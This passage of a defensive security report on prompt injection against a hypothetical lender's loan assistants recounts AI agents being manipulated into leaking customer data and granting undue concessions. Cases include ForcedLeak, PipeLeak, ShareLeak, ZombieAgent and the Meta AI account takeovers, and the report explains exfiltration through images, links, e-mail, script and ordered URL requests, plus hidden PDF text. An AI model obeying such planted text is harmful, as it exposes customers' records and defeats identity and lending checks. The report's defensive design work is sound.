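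Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that the connector does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledged that the agent in this case ran with higher privileges. Both accounts are accurate, since the rules were in force but didn't apply to that role. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. It found that wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using classifiers to detect dangerous content reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Its main advice is never to connect agents directly to production data. Fernhill should therefore count its engineers' coding tools among its assistants, because an engineer investigating a fault in the ticket system could trigger the same attack without using either official assistant.

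### The reported test of a bank's loan chatbot

In April 2025 the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny reported that testers had manipulated a bank's loan chatbot a few months earlier and obtained a detailed list of approved loans with clients' names. The story has been widely repeated but is unconfirmed. If confirmed, it would be the closest match to Fernhill's situation.

The opening of that article closely matches a March 2025 commentary by Duranton and Lyon, both of the consulting firm BCG, which the opinion service Project Syndicate distributed and The Korea Times ran as *What AI can learn from aviation safety* (2025). The commentary adds that the testers impersonated an administrator, approved unauthorised loans and altered data in the bank's systems. It doesn't name the bank, the testers or any published report, and no first-hand account has surfaced. The Czech article therefore doesn't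 independently confirm the story, which remains unverified. If the story is true, it describes a direct attack. The design flaws above would be enough to explain it, but nobody outside the test can check which of them the bank had.

### Relying on the model to refuse

Instructing the model to keep customers' data confidential is simpler than redesigning access. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this. They filled a Salesforce customer-management system with synthetic records, more than 29,000 for a company that sells to businesses and more than 54,000 for one that sells to consumers. The agents could search these records and write queries against them. The 4,280 test requests included 480 that an agent should refuse, and a third of those asked for other customers' private information, such as telephone numbers or order details. A separate model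 judged whether the agent refused each request or otherwise recognised that the information was confidential.

All the agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality. Prompts that told them to protect sensitive data helped, but often made the agents worse at their ordinary work. Even without such prompts, leading agents completed about 58% of tasks that took a single exchange and 35% of those that required a conversation. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so these figures shouldn't be used to predict how a current model would behave.

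In Corporate Compliance Insights, an employee of the technology-services company TELUS Digital describes a newer test of 24 models set up as banking assistants. Attacks worked on every model, with success rates from 1% to over 64%, and some models refused a request and then disclosed the information anyway. The published examples concern a bank's internal scoring rules. Models might be less likely to disclose customers' records, which are the main concern here, so the test is only indirect evidence about whether those records would leak.

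Even the best of these rates would protect Fernhill poorly. Suppose its model wrongly discloses a file in 1% of attempts, and an attacker asks once for each of the 40,000 applications. The attacker would expect to get about 400 files, and could get more by asking again. Fernhill could slow the attack by limiting the number of requests, but the model could still make a mistake on any request it received.

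An attacker can't extract data that the assistant has no way to fetch. In 2023 the software company Honeycomb noticed people trying to get customer information out of its language-model tool, which had no connection to such data (The Washington Times, 2023). Fernhill's assistant needs access to Pask's application to answer her, but Fernhill can block its access to all other applications.

### Binding the session to one applicant

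The remedy has four steps, none of which depends on the model's judgement.

1. When Pask logs in, Fernhill's server creates a session and records her applicant number in it. The record stays on the server, so nothing typed or planted in the conversation can change it.
2. When the model calls a tool, the software that runs the tool takes the applicant number from the session and passes it to the database along with the query. The model never supplies it.
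3. The database enforces a row-level permission on every table that holds customers' data, and returns a row only if it belongs to that applicant.
4. Fernhill removes the application number from the tool's parameters. The model can ask for "the application" or "the documents received", but has nowhere to enter a number. If Pask has two applications, the software gives the model two labels that work only in her session.

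The labels in the fourth step are a simple kind of capability, because each one identifies an application and works only for someone entitled to see that application.

Let *T* be a table, *q*(*r*) the condition that the model's request places on a row *r*, *a*(*r*) the applicant to whom the row belongs, and *u* the applicant who logged in. The database returns

$$R = \{\, r \in T : q(r) \ \text{and}\ a(r) = u \,\}$$

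Injected text can't change *u*, so the result never includes another customer's rows, even if the text changes *q* to a condition that every row in the table meets.

The database rule is useful even with the narrower tool in place, because the narrower tool protects only the queries that go through it and Fernhill will add more tools. If a new tool has a bug, the database rule still applies. The narrower tool is also useful because it removes the easiest way for injected text to attempt a wider search.

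Two mistakes can defeat this design even though it still appears to be in place. The first is to connect the software through an account that is exempt from the rules, as in the Supabase demonstration. Pandya's chatbot also ran as "postgres", which by default has full administrator powers in PostgreSQL, a common database system, so row-level permissions would not have stopped him. The second is to combine row-level permissions with free-form queries. Developers often pass the customer's identity to PostgreSQL as a setting on the connection, and a query can change that setting. An attacker can therefore get a model that may write any query to change *u*. Fernhill should use prewritten queries in which the model chooses only harmless details, such as a range of dates.

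The same identity has to control access to every other data store. Each indexed passage and saved note should carry its owner's applicant number, and the software should exclude other applicants' material before the search instead of relying on the model to ignore it afterwards. A cached answer that draws on personal data should be available only to the applicant it was written for, though everyone can share an answer about Fernhill's opening hours. Restricting cached answers raises costs somewhat, because the software will reuse fewer of them.

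Fernhill should also specify which fields each tool can write, so that a tool for correcting a telephone number can't alter an interest rate. Tenable's agent let customers edit their own reservations, and its permission to edit included the price, so a tester cut a trip's price from $1,000 to $0. Limiting the agent to the customer's own records wouldn't have prevented this, because the reservation belonged to the tester.

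Here are the two designs for Fernhill's customer assistant.

| | Shared account, any application number | Session bound to one applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Applications within reach of one conversation | 40,000 | 1 |
| What blocks a request for someone else's file | The model's refusal | The database |
| Expected leak from 40,000 requests if the model fails 1% of the time | About 400 files | No other applicant's file |
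| What Fernhill must get right | Every reply | The login, the rules on every table, and the separation of indexes, notes and caches |

The approach in the last row still takes a lot of work, and a team can overlook a database table. But engineers can check a database rule by logging in as one test applicant and requesting another's records, and the result won't depend on how they phrase the request.

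### What a single customer's file still exposes

The two-cent transfer would work just as well if each conversation were limited to one customer's records, because every record it involves belongs to the customer who asks. Positive Security also showed that planted text could compromise the banking session of the customer using the chatbot. An attacker may still reach many conversations, since sending two cents to 10,000 customers costs €200.

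The limit also depends on the login. Someone who steals Pask's password can read her file, and an assistant that can change account details may help an attacker get into her account, as happened in the account takeovers through Meta's support assistant.

Joint applications are harder because one application can contain several people's data. Suppose Pask applies with her partner and her uncle guarantees the loan, so the file holds three people's payslips. Her uncle provided his payslips so that Fernhill could judge whether he could cover the debt. That doesn't mean he agreed to let Pask see his salary, but a rule that grants access to everything under one application number would let her see it.

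Fernhill therefore needs to record whose data each document contains and who may see it, as well as which application it supports. Pask might be allowed to see that her uncle's payslip has arrived but not to read it. Some of these decisions are matters of policy and can change during a loan. For example, a couple may separate, and one of them may have good reason to hide a new address from the other. Fernhill has to make these decisions before the database can enforce them, and the assistant shouldn't make them during a conversation.

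A guarantor or joint applicant can also be the attacker. When Pask's assistant reads the application she shares with her partner, anything the partner typed there is outside text. If the assistant can also fetch Pask's private documents, the partner may be able to influence what it does with them.

### Staff who need more than one file

Underwriters need more than one applicant's records, but they seldom need all 40,000 at once. With per-case access, the staff-side assistant starts a new conversation with an empty context whenever an underwriter opens a file, and the database limits that conversation to that file. The underwriter can still review 30 files in a day, but text planted in one of them can't reach the other 29.

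Per-case access greatly reduces what a malicious applicant can gain. If the applicant's hidden text takes control of the assistant, it can reach only the applicant's own file, most of which they already know. Important exceptions may include a guarantor's payslip, an underwriter's suspicions of fraud, or Fernhill's internal score. Fernhill can withhold some of these from conversations that don't need them. Per-case access also doesn't prevent a false summary of the applicant's own file.

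David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing, which leads to the same design. If this were applied strictly, an assistant reading Pask's form could do only what Pask could do, which is too little for an underwriter who needs the internal score. Per-case access is a compromise that lets the assistant read more about the applicant than the applicant can, but nothing about unrelated people.

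Some jobs do require searching across customers' records. A fraud investigator may want to know whether the same employer's telephone number appears in other applications, and a manager may want a list of all files that have waited more than ten days. An assistant with access to every file can easily answer these questions, but one malicious form among the 40,000 may then be enough to make it leak other customers' records.

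Most of these searches don't need a model to read applicants' prose. Ordinary software can compare the telephone numbers or count the days, then return a list of application numbers. The investigator then opens the relevant files one at a time, each in its own conversation. This is slower, and it will miss patterns that appear only in free text, such as the same unusual excuse in twelve applications. If Fernhill decides that finding those patterns is worth the risk, it should give that search to a few named investigators and keep it out of the assistant that every underwriter uses.

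## Closing the routes by which data can leave

Even when each conversation is limited to one applicant, planted text can still direct the assistant to that applicant's file. An attacker who is not in the conversation then needs a way to get the data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can read private data, it processes text the attacker controls, and it can communicate outward. This kind of theft fails if any one of them is missing.

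A lender's assistant will nearly always meet the first two conditions, because most of its job is reading outsiders' documents alongside private records. The third condition, a way to send data out, is usually easier to remove. Willison lists more than a dozen products with this weakness and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He also warns that vendors can't protect a customer this way if the customer combines tools from different sources. Fernhill chose its own four tools, so it has to find and close those routes itself.

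### How data gets out

The least obvious exit route is an image. When a chat window displays an image stored on another website, the browser requests it from that site, and the site's owner can read the full address requested. If the model writes an image address that contains Pask's salary, the owner receives her salary as soon as the answer appears, even if Pask clicks nothing.

A link can carry data in the same way, but normally someone has to click it, although some messaging programs fetch links automatically to show a preview. The best-known early case is EchoLeak, which Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed by June. An attacker's e-mail led Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, to find private data and put it in the address of a link (Willison, 2025). The Next Web classes the complete attack as zero-click, meaning that the victim had to do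 nothing.

E-mail is more direct because the model can call a tool that delivers the data. Text messages and messages to other companies' systems work the same way.

The assistant can also write data into a record that the attacker can read later, as happened with the support ticket in the Supabase demonstration. Willison gives a similar example from the code-sharing site GitHub, where an agent could leak private data through a pull request (a proposed change to a project). If Fernhill's staff-side assistant can post messages that applicants see in the app, a malicious applicant can get data out through those messages, without an e-mail or a link.

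The most dangerous route is script, which is code that runs in the customer's browser. If the chat window runs script from an answer, the attacker can read the data and also use the customer's login.

### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. In 2025, Noma Security showed how a stranger could steal data from an Agentforce user by filling in a contact form. The attack, called ForcedLeak, had five steps.

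1. The attacker submitted a Web-to-Lead form, which companies use to collect the details of potential customers, known as leads. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, the form's description field accepted 42,000 characters.
2. An employee later asked the agent an ordinary question about that lead, and the software fetched the record with the planted text in it.
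3. The model followed the planted text and looked up the e-mail addresses of other leads.
4. It ended its answer with an image whose address contained those e-mail addresses.
5. The employee's browser requested the image, which sent the data to the researchers.

The browser should have refused the last request because Salesforce used a content security policy, a website's rules for where the browser may load images, scripts and other material from. But one of the domains the policy allowed had expired. The researchers bought it for five dollars, and the browser then treated their server as a trusted source.

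Willison (2025) notes that the planted text placed its important requests among harmless questions, including one about mixing colours. The researchers had already checked that the agent would answer general questions, so they knew it wasn't limited to sales work.

ForcedLeak scores 9.4 out of 10 for severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. According to Nudge Security, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, Salesforce acknowledged it on 31 July and fixed it on 8 September, and the details became public on 25 September. Salesforce took back control of the expired domain. It also began to enforce an allowlist of permitted web addresses on its agents' output (The Hacker News, 2025).

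The original list was presumably correct when written, but it became unsafe when a domain registration lapsed, even though nobody had changed Salesforce's software. A lender that relies on such a list therefore needs someone to check regularly that the company still owns or trusts every entry.

### PipeLeak and ShareLeak

Salesforce's fix, a list of trusted web addresses, did not stop an agent from sending data by e-mail. In April 2026 another security company, Capsule Security, published an attack called PipeLeak, which also began with text in a public lead form. The agent e-mailed the records to the attacker with a tool it was authorised to use. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), Capsule found no limit on how many records the agent would send, and the employee who triggered the agent saw no sign of the leak.

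Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Salesforce has patched the flaw. In a narrower statement quoted by Claw Times, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now requires human confirmation of e-mail actions by default. The statement leaves open whether a variation on the attack would work if a customer turned the confirmation off.

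Capsule found a similar flaw, ShareLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the agent-building tool that Tenable used for its travel agent. The attacker entered a fake system message in the comment field of a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents and lists. Copilot Studio joined this text directly to the agent's instructions. The agent then searched connected lists for customer data and e-mailed the results to the attacker through Outlook. Microsoft's data-loss prevention software, meant to stop sensitive data from leaving, did not intervene because it treated the agent's use of Outlook as legitimate. ShareLeak's severity score is 7.5.

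Accounts differ on whether Microsoft's patch worked. Claw Times reports that it did not fully prevent the leak, and the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI Agents* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that data left "despite patches". Both accounts probably misread events that VentureBeat's headline conflates. VentureBeat's article says that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's testing, but the data left anyway. Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, but the article describes no test of the patched version.

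Microsoft's own filing also doesn't support the claim that the patch failed. Microsoft filed the public record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which is dated 22 January. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's ratings, lists an official fix and no known exploitation. A vendor's record can't prove that its fix works, but the dates make it very likely that the data left before the patch, during a researchers' test and despite an alert.

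The alert matters to Fernhill because software that flags a suspicious tool call but lets it run may help the security team learn about the theft sooner, but it doesn't stop the applicant's data from leaving. Capsule would agree, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells software that checks agents' tool calls before they run. It also launched publicly on the day it disclosed the two flaws.

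### Script in a banking session

Positive Security found a more serious exit route in July 2026, when it tried the new assistant at its own business bank. The weakness was in how the chat window displayed answers. Web pages use HTML, in which angle brackets mark commands to the browser. A page that displays other people's text should escape it, converting those brackets into a form that the browser shows as ordinary characters. The bank's chat window did not reliably escape the assistant's answers.

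A tester asked the assistant to add a payee whose name contained the HTML for an image, and the browser tried to load the image. A safeguard blocked one attempt to add a script, but a less common form of the script ran within two minutes of the tester first using the chatbot. A longer version loaded more code from an outside server, sent requests to the bank as the logged-in customer, and sent the result to the testers. They retrieved only the user's own e-mail address. The page had no content security policy, and the testers judged that multi-factor authentication was the only remaining obstacle to emptying the account.

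At that point, the attack still worked only if a customer typed it into their own chat. The testers then found two ways for an outsider to deliver it. In one, they hid the script and some mildly worded instructions as white text in a PDF invoice. When the customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, the script ran.

The testers also used payment references. European transfers don't allow angle brackets in a reference, which would normally make a script attack through that field very unlikely. They wrote substitutes for the forbidden characters, split the text between two one-cent transfers, and relied on the model to decode and join the parts. A check on the stored references would have found no script, because the script did not exist until the model wrote it, so the check has to be on the model's answer.

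The payment-reference demonstration is less complete than the PDF one. In the video, the user's own prompt repeats some of the instructions, because the testers were wary of sending too many such payments through live banking systems. They claim that a customer could trigger the attack just by asking for this month's transactions, which is plausible, but the video doesn't show it.

The bank first classified the flaw as one that users could exploit only against themselves. After further explanation, it fixed the flaw on 15 July, two days after the report. In a quick retest, the chatbot's answers seemed always to be escaped. The chatbot had automatically forwarded one of the testers' conversations to a human support agent. If the agent's screen also rendered HTML, the script might have run with the agent's access, but nobody tested this. At Fernhill, an underwriter who opens a customer's chat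 history could face the same risk.

### Controls for each route

Fernhill needs a control on every route, because an attacker needs only one that works.

| Exit route | Control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Display no images in answers | Doesn't affect links or e-mail |
| Link | Software inserts approved links | An approved site may change hands or forward data |
| E-mail | Software chooses the recipient | The recipient may be the attacker |
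| Script | Escape every answer, with a content security policy as a second barrier | One screen that fails to escape answers |
| Record that outsiders can read | Write only to staff-only fields | Staff or software may copy the text elsewhere |

Lenders lose little by banning images from replies, since an answer about a missing payslip doesn't need a picture. The ban has to cover images written in Markdown, a simple formatting notation that models often use. Many chat windows escape the HTML in an answer and then convert its Markdown into new HTML, which can include images and links. Fernhill can use a converter that supports only paragraphs, lists and bold type.

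The order of these steps also matters. According to ThreatCluster's account of research by the security company Varonis, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called SearchLeak got past a safeguard that made HTML in the answer harmless. The safeguard ran only when the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer piece by piece, so the image request went out before the safeguard ran. Fernhill should escape each piece before sending it to the browser, and do the same on every screen that displays the assistant's output, including case notes.

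A content security policy is useful if someone forgets to escape an answer, because the browser enforces it separately. Fernhill's policy should allow images and scripts only from a few named servers of its own. SearchLeak shows the danger of including a large outside service. Copilot's policy allowed images from Bing, which can fetch an image from any address a user supplies. The attacker put the stolen data in an address for Bing to fetch, so the browser contacted only a permitted site and Bing passed the data on. A content security policy also doesn't control an e-mail tool or requests from Fernhill's own servers, and it generally doesn't stop a customer from following a link.

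Links need a separate check. Tenable (2025), examining ChatGPT, explains that vendors check web addresses in a model's answers because they could send users to a malicious site or carry data away. A checker has to judge every address the model might write, including redirects. Fernhill can avoid most of that work by not letting the model write addresses. The model would instead choose a label, such as "upload page", and ordinary software would insert the corresponding link, so the model couldn't put Pask's salary in the address. However, the assistant couldn't direct her to a useful page that Fernhill hadn't listed, such as a debt charity's.

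### Fixed recipients

Fernhill can replace an e-mail tool that accepts any address with one that sends only to the applicant. Software takes the address from the application, so planted text can't supply a different one. This would have stopped PipeLeak and ShareLeak as Capsule demonstrated them. For Copilot Studio agents, VentureBeat recommends restricting outgoing e-mail to the organisation's own domains, which would suit Fernhill's internal messages but not its letters to applicants.

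Restricting the e-mail tool to the address on record protects customers only if an attacker can't change that record. Fernhill's assistants also have a tool for changing contact details. If planted text leads the model to replace Pask's address with the attacker's and then send her a summary of her file, the e-mail tool will send the summary to the attacker, whose address is now the one on record. A reviewer who examined the two tools separately might approve both without noticing this risk.

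The attacker can also be the applicant, whose uploaded payslip might contain hidden instructions that lead the staff-side assistant to e-mail them something Fernhill withholds from applicants, such as their internal score. In staff-side conversations, Fernhill could let the model choose only from prewritten messages with no free text, such as a request for a missing page. Underwriters would then have to write unusual letters themselves.

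Even a message to the right person can leak data. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could send e-mail to its own user's inbox without approval. The messages could contain images from outside websites, so opening a message could send data to an attacker. That data could include download links that let the attacker retrieve the user's files without logging in. Fernhill can prevent this by sending the assistant's messages as plain text and removing any web address that its software didn't insert.

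It also matters who can start the agent. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* criticises the consulting firm McKinsey for setting up a customer-service agent that any incoming e-mail would trigger. An attacker can then choose when the attack runs and repeat it with different wording, without waiting for an employee to ask a question. Fernhill has to accept e-mail from anyone, but it can store a message from an unknown sender until an employee opens it.

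To prevent leaks through records, Fernhill needs to know who can read each field. An outside attacker can't read a note that only underwriters see until someone pastes it into a letter or the customer assistant gains access to it. The field inventory can list readers both inside and outside the firm. Fernhill can then block the assistant from writing to any field with an outside reader when the conversation contains data that reader shouldn't have.

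### Why blocking altered addresses was not enough

Many attacks give the model a web address and have it add stolen data to the end. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open links only exactly as it received them. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, shows how Radware got around this rule. The attacker supplied many complete addresses in advance and assigned each one a meaning. ChatGPT then revealed private data by opening particular addresses in a particular order, without altering any of them.

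If the model can choose among *N* possible actions, counting "open nothing" as one of them, each choice can reveal up to

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

of information. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, *N* is 37 and each choice reveals up to 5.2 bits, which is enough for one character. Pask's four-digit monthly salary would take four requests. Even a single address leaves two options, so one bit can escape. That is enough to tell an attacker whether she has missed a payment.

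The attacker learns from a request's arrival, whatever the request contains, so a defence has to restrict where requests can go. Radware's main version of the attack also sent requests from OpenAI's servers, where no rule in the user's browser could have stopped them. Radware reported it on 26 September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI stopped the agent from opening links that came from e-mails, except for some well-known addresses.

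Radware also got ChatGPT to save malicious instructions in its memory, so later conversations leaked data too. Closing the route would stop those leaks, but the saved instructions would remain and could take effect again if Fernhill later opened a new one. The security team should delete the saved instructions as well as block the request.

Fernhill's assistants have no tool for opening web pages, which is the simplest protection against ZombieAgent. Underwriters will probably push for one so that the assistant can check an employer's website. Fernhill could instead let them open the site themselves, or have separate software fetch it without access to the applicant's file.

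### When the customer hands over the data

Even if Fernhill closes all of these routes, planted text can still change what Pask reads. One example is the false reauthentication request in Blue41's test, and an attacker can make such a request without a link. The assistant might give Pask a telephone number and tell her to call about a problem with her application. If she calls and reads out her date of birth and a security code, the attacker gets them without the assistant sending anything, so Fernhill has no image request, e-mail or script to block.

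Fernhill can make this harder by filtering out of answers any telephone number that isn't its own, though the filter may miss numbers written in words. It can also display a permanent notice that it never asks for security codes by telephone. Some customers will ignore the notice, especially if the assistant appears to contradict it.

The attacker may not need to put any contact details in the answer. If they already have Pask's number, the planted text only has to make the assistant tell her that Fernhill will call this afternoon and that she should answer the caller's questions.

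## Keeping identity checks and loan decisions outside the model

Planted text can harm Fernhill even if no data leaks. Before a lender pays out a loan, it has to confirm who the applicant is and that they can afford the instalments. If an assistant takes part in these checks, planted text can cause the lender to skip one.

In the simplest case, the model itself decides that a check is complete. If Fernhill's instructions tell it to submit a file once identity is confirmed, a sentence in an uploaded letter claiming that a branch confirmed it last week may be enough. The model may also fill in a field that a later system relies on, such as by writing "verified" in the identity column, and the payment software, which reads only that column, releases the money. Or it may call a tool that performs no check of its own, such as one that changes an e-mail address for anyone who asks. In each case,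 Fernhill's software accepts the model's output as proof that somebody did the check.

### The Instagram takeovers

In 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through a support assistant whose tools lacked a check. Meta had announced in March that the assistant would be available to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and could reset passwords. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* first reported the attacks, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method that circulated on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to appear near the account owner's home town, started a password reset, and asked the assistant to link the account to a new e-mail address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used the code to set a new password.

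The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives Meta's official total of 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. The total is probably a maximum, because Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes that state's count of 37 as an upper bound, since some of the people who used the accounts may have been their real owners. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a New York Times report that about 34,000 accounts were affected and roughly 20,000 of those were compromised. The larger figure might include accounts that the attackers could not enter even after resetting the passwords.

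Meta's letter states that the assistant worked as intended and attributes the failure to a bug in separate code, which should have compared the e-mail address in the request with the one on the account. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* instead faults the chatbot for not verifying identity as a human agent would have. If Meta is right, a stricter model might have refused some of the attackers, but the reliable fix was to compare the two addresses in ordinary software.

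The attackers typed their requests into the chat, so this was direct manipulation. The case matters for indirect injection because the faulty code would have sent the reset link no matter what prompted the model to request it. If Fernhill's tool for changing contact details had the same flaw, a sentence in an employer's letter could trigger a change while an underwriter had the file open.

The one-time code offered no protection, because it proved only that the attacker controlled an address the attacker had supplied. Two-factor authentication did work, and that check happened at login, where the assistant could not influence it. Meta wrote in its letter that attackers could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication, and Krebs on Security reported that the hackers said the same.

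### Customers who ask for more than they are due

If the model can grant a benefit on its own authority, attackers may not need to find a missing check. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested how easily customers can persuade a model to give undue refunds and other concessions. Five models each replied to 100 attack messages across ten customer service settings, including a bank chatbot. Two models then scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how fully it gave the attacker what they wanted, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack.

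Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support, roughly 13 to 17% against the bank chatbot, and 2 to 6% in the safest settings, such as a healthcare portal. After adjusting for the setting and the judge, Zhang estimated a success rate of 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, with the other three models in between. The most effective technique was to split a request into harmless-looking parts and have the model combine them.

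The benchmark covers direct injection only. The models had no tools and read no documents, and the judges were given only the first reply, so a successful attack means only that the model agreed to a refund. The bank result rests on about ten messages, and both judges were among the models under test. The figures can't predict how Fernhill's assistants would behave, but they are a good reason not to treat a model's agreement as entitling the customer to anything. If the model tells a customer that Fernhill has waived a fee, the fee should stay in the accounts until software that applies Fernhill's rules removes it.

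### A loan file with hidden text

Suppose Victor Hale applies to Fernhill for a loan with a monthly instalment of €1,800. The bank statement he uploads contains text that the extraction software can read but an underwriter can't see. That text can change the result at four stages.

| Stage | What the hidden text could change | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Hale's income, or the amount he wants to borrow | Compare with a source Hale can't edit |
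| Summary | Leaves out a missed payment, or describes an unconfirmed job as confirmed | Show the underwriter the underlying records |
| Identity status | Sets the field to "verified" | Let only the identity-checking service write to it |
| Decision | Recommends approval, or submits the file early | Calculate the limits in code when the file is submitted |

An error at one stage carries over to the next. If the extraction stage records a false income, the summary states it as fact, and the model that recommends a decision may never see the original statement.

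There seem to be no documented cases of this attack at a lender. The poisoned bank statement in FinBox Research's *The risk hiding inside every uploaded document* is hypothetical, and Snyk's *Prompt Injection Exploits Invisible PDF Text to Pass Credit Score Analysis* demonstrates the attack only on a mock banking application.

The nearest case in a real company's system comes from retail. *How a 30-Word PDF Approved Unsafe Products for Shipment* (Mound, 2026) describes a penetration test of a retailer's software for checking product safety documents. The testers submitted a PDF with 30 words of plain text and no laboratory results. The model treated the text as fact and reported that the product had passed its test and that the order and product numbers were valid. A lender that uses a model to check whether payslips are in order has much the same system.

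People have also hidden such text in documents where they risked serious consequences if caught. 404 Media reports that a court found nearly invisible text in a plaintiff's pleadings, instructing any AI system that reviewed them to favour the plaintiff. Fear of being caught may therefore deter fewer loan applicants than lenders hope.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that injected instructions shifted most models' ratings of papers towards acceptance or rejection, whichever the attacker wanted, but barely affected a few models. Even without an attack, the models rated papers more generously than human reviewers did. If they are similarly lenient with loan files, which the study didn't test, an applicant's hidden text would reinforce an existing bias towards approval.

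Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinVault*, tested ten models in simulated financial workflows and judged an attack's success by what happened in the simulated system. On average, attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against the most resistant model and 50% against the least resistant. In the scenarios labelled "credit and lending", the range was lower, at 2.7% to 41.3%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the clear numerical rules in credit decisions. That explanation is plausible, but only two of the seven scenarios in the group concern lending, and the others include insurance claims and investment advice. The attacks also arrived as users' requests, so the figures are weak evidence about text hidden in uploads.

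An injection can also harm the applicant. A hostile ex-partner could send Hale a cent with a payment reference that leads the model to recommend refusal. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the reasons. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) points out that if an injection changed the decision without anyone noticing, the stated reasons may be false, and the lender may have broken that law even if nobody suffers further harm. Fernhill would then have to find and correct the affected decisions as well as block the attack.

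### A correct calculation with a false income

The obvious response for Fernhill is to move its lending rules from the model's instructions into code. Arslan (2026) tested this in *Janus* with 50 invented loan applications, ten of which contained injections. One call to the model extracted the details of each application, and another recommended whether to approve it. The lender's limit was €5,000.

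When the prompt included the €5,000 limit, the model declined all 22 applications that exceeded it or contained an injection, so a check in code made no difference. When only the code contained the limit, the model approved six loans above it. Three were ordinary requests and three contained injections, including one for €25,000 with a claim that a branch manager had already approved it. The check in code reduced the number of these loans the agent paid from six to zero.

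The second result was inevitable, as Arslan acknowledges, because any program that compares the amount with €5,000 would have refused those loans. The first result is a fair argument for putting the rule in the prompt as well. But ten injections are a small sample, and an applicant who fails once can try again with different wording. The comparison in code takes almost no computation and gives the same answer every time.

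However, the check is reliable only if the number it receives is correct. Two of the injections led the model to record a request for €4,000 where Arslan had labelled the true amounts as €40,000 and €60,000. The model declined both at the next stage, but in a replay that approved every application, both passed the check and received €4,000. A false loan amount limits the lender's exposure because the lender pays out only that amount, but with a false income, Fernhill would lend Hale the full sum.

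Fernhill's rule is that the instalment may take up at most 35% of monthly income. The text of Hale's statement claims that he earns €6,200 a month, while the transactions Fernhill imports directly from his bank show €3,900. The code calculates

$$\frac{1{,}800}{6{,}200} \approx 29\% \qquad\qquad \frac{1{,}800}{3{,}900} \approx 46\%$$

Hale passes on the first income but fails on the second. The arithmetic is correct both times, so testing the code would not reveal a fault. The income in the hidden text doesn't have to be extravagant, since any figure above about €5,143 is enough for this loan to pass. On his real income, Fernhill would allow an instalment of at most €1,365.

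Fernhill therefore has to check the extracted figure against a source that the document's author doesn't control. Reading the same document again doesn't help, even with a second model. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that extracts access rules from written policies and then verifies each rule against the source text. When the researchers inserted 24 malicious sentences, the system extracted the rule the attacker wanted from 16 of them. The verification step couldn't catch these rules because they really were in the document. Fernhill would have the same problem if it asked a model to confirm the €6,200 income in Hale's statement, because the statement does give that figure.

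Many underwriting assistants may share this weakness. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage assistants, reports that lenders have begun to use agents. In its set-up, the assistant answers an underwriter's questions using a borrower's declared finances and bank statement. Comparing these documents can expose a contradiction, but not a false figure that appears in both.

The bank's transaction data is better evidence, though Hale can influence it too. A friend could send him €2,300 a month with the reference "salary", which would exactly close the gap. A model that identifies salary by reading references may count these payments, so the software should instead count only payments from an account it has matched to his employer. A mismatch can also be innocent, since Hale may receive part of his pay at another bank. If the comparison fails, the software should therefore send the file to an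 underwriter and not refuse the loan automatically.

### Putting the checks inside the tools

A check works only if the model cannot bypass it. The natural place for Fernhill's affordability and identity checks is the tool that submits a file for decision, which should work as follows.

1. The model calls the tool with no details beyond the request to submit. The session already determines which application is open.
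2. The tool reads the identity result from a field that only the identity-checking service can write to. The assistant's database account has permission to read this field but not to change it.
3. It reads the income along with a record of where the figure came from, and rejects any figure whose only source is an uploaded document.
4. It calculates the ratio, applies the limit, and either submits the file or returns the reason for refusing.

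With this design, hidden text can make the model call the tool too early, but the tool will refuse. The text can also make the model falsely tell the underwriter that identity checks are complete, though this doesn't release any money. The payment system should repeat the identity check before it pays, in case another program submits files by a different route.

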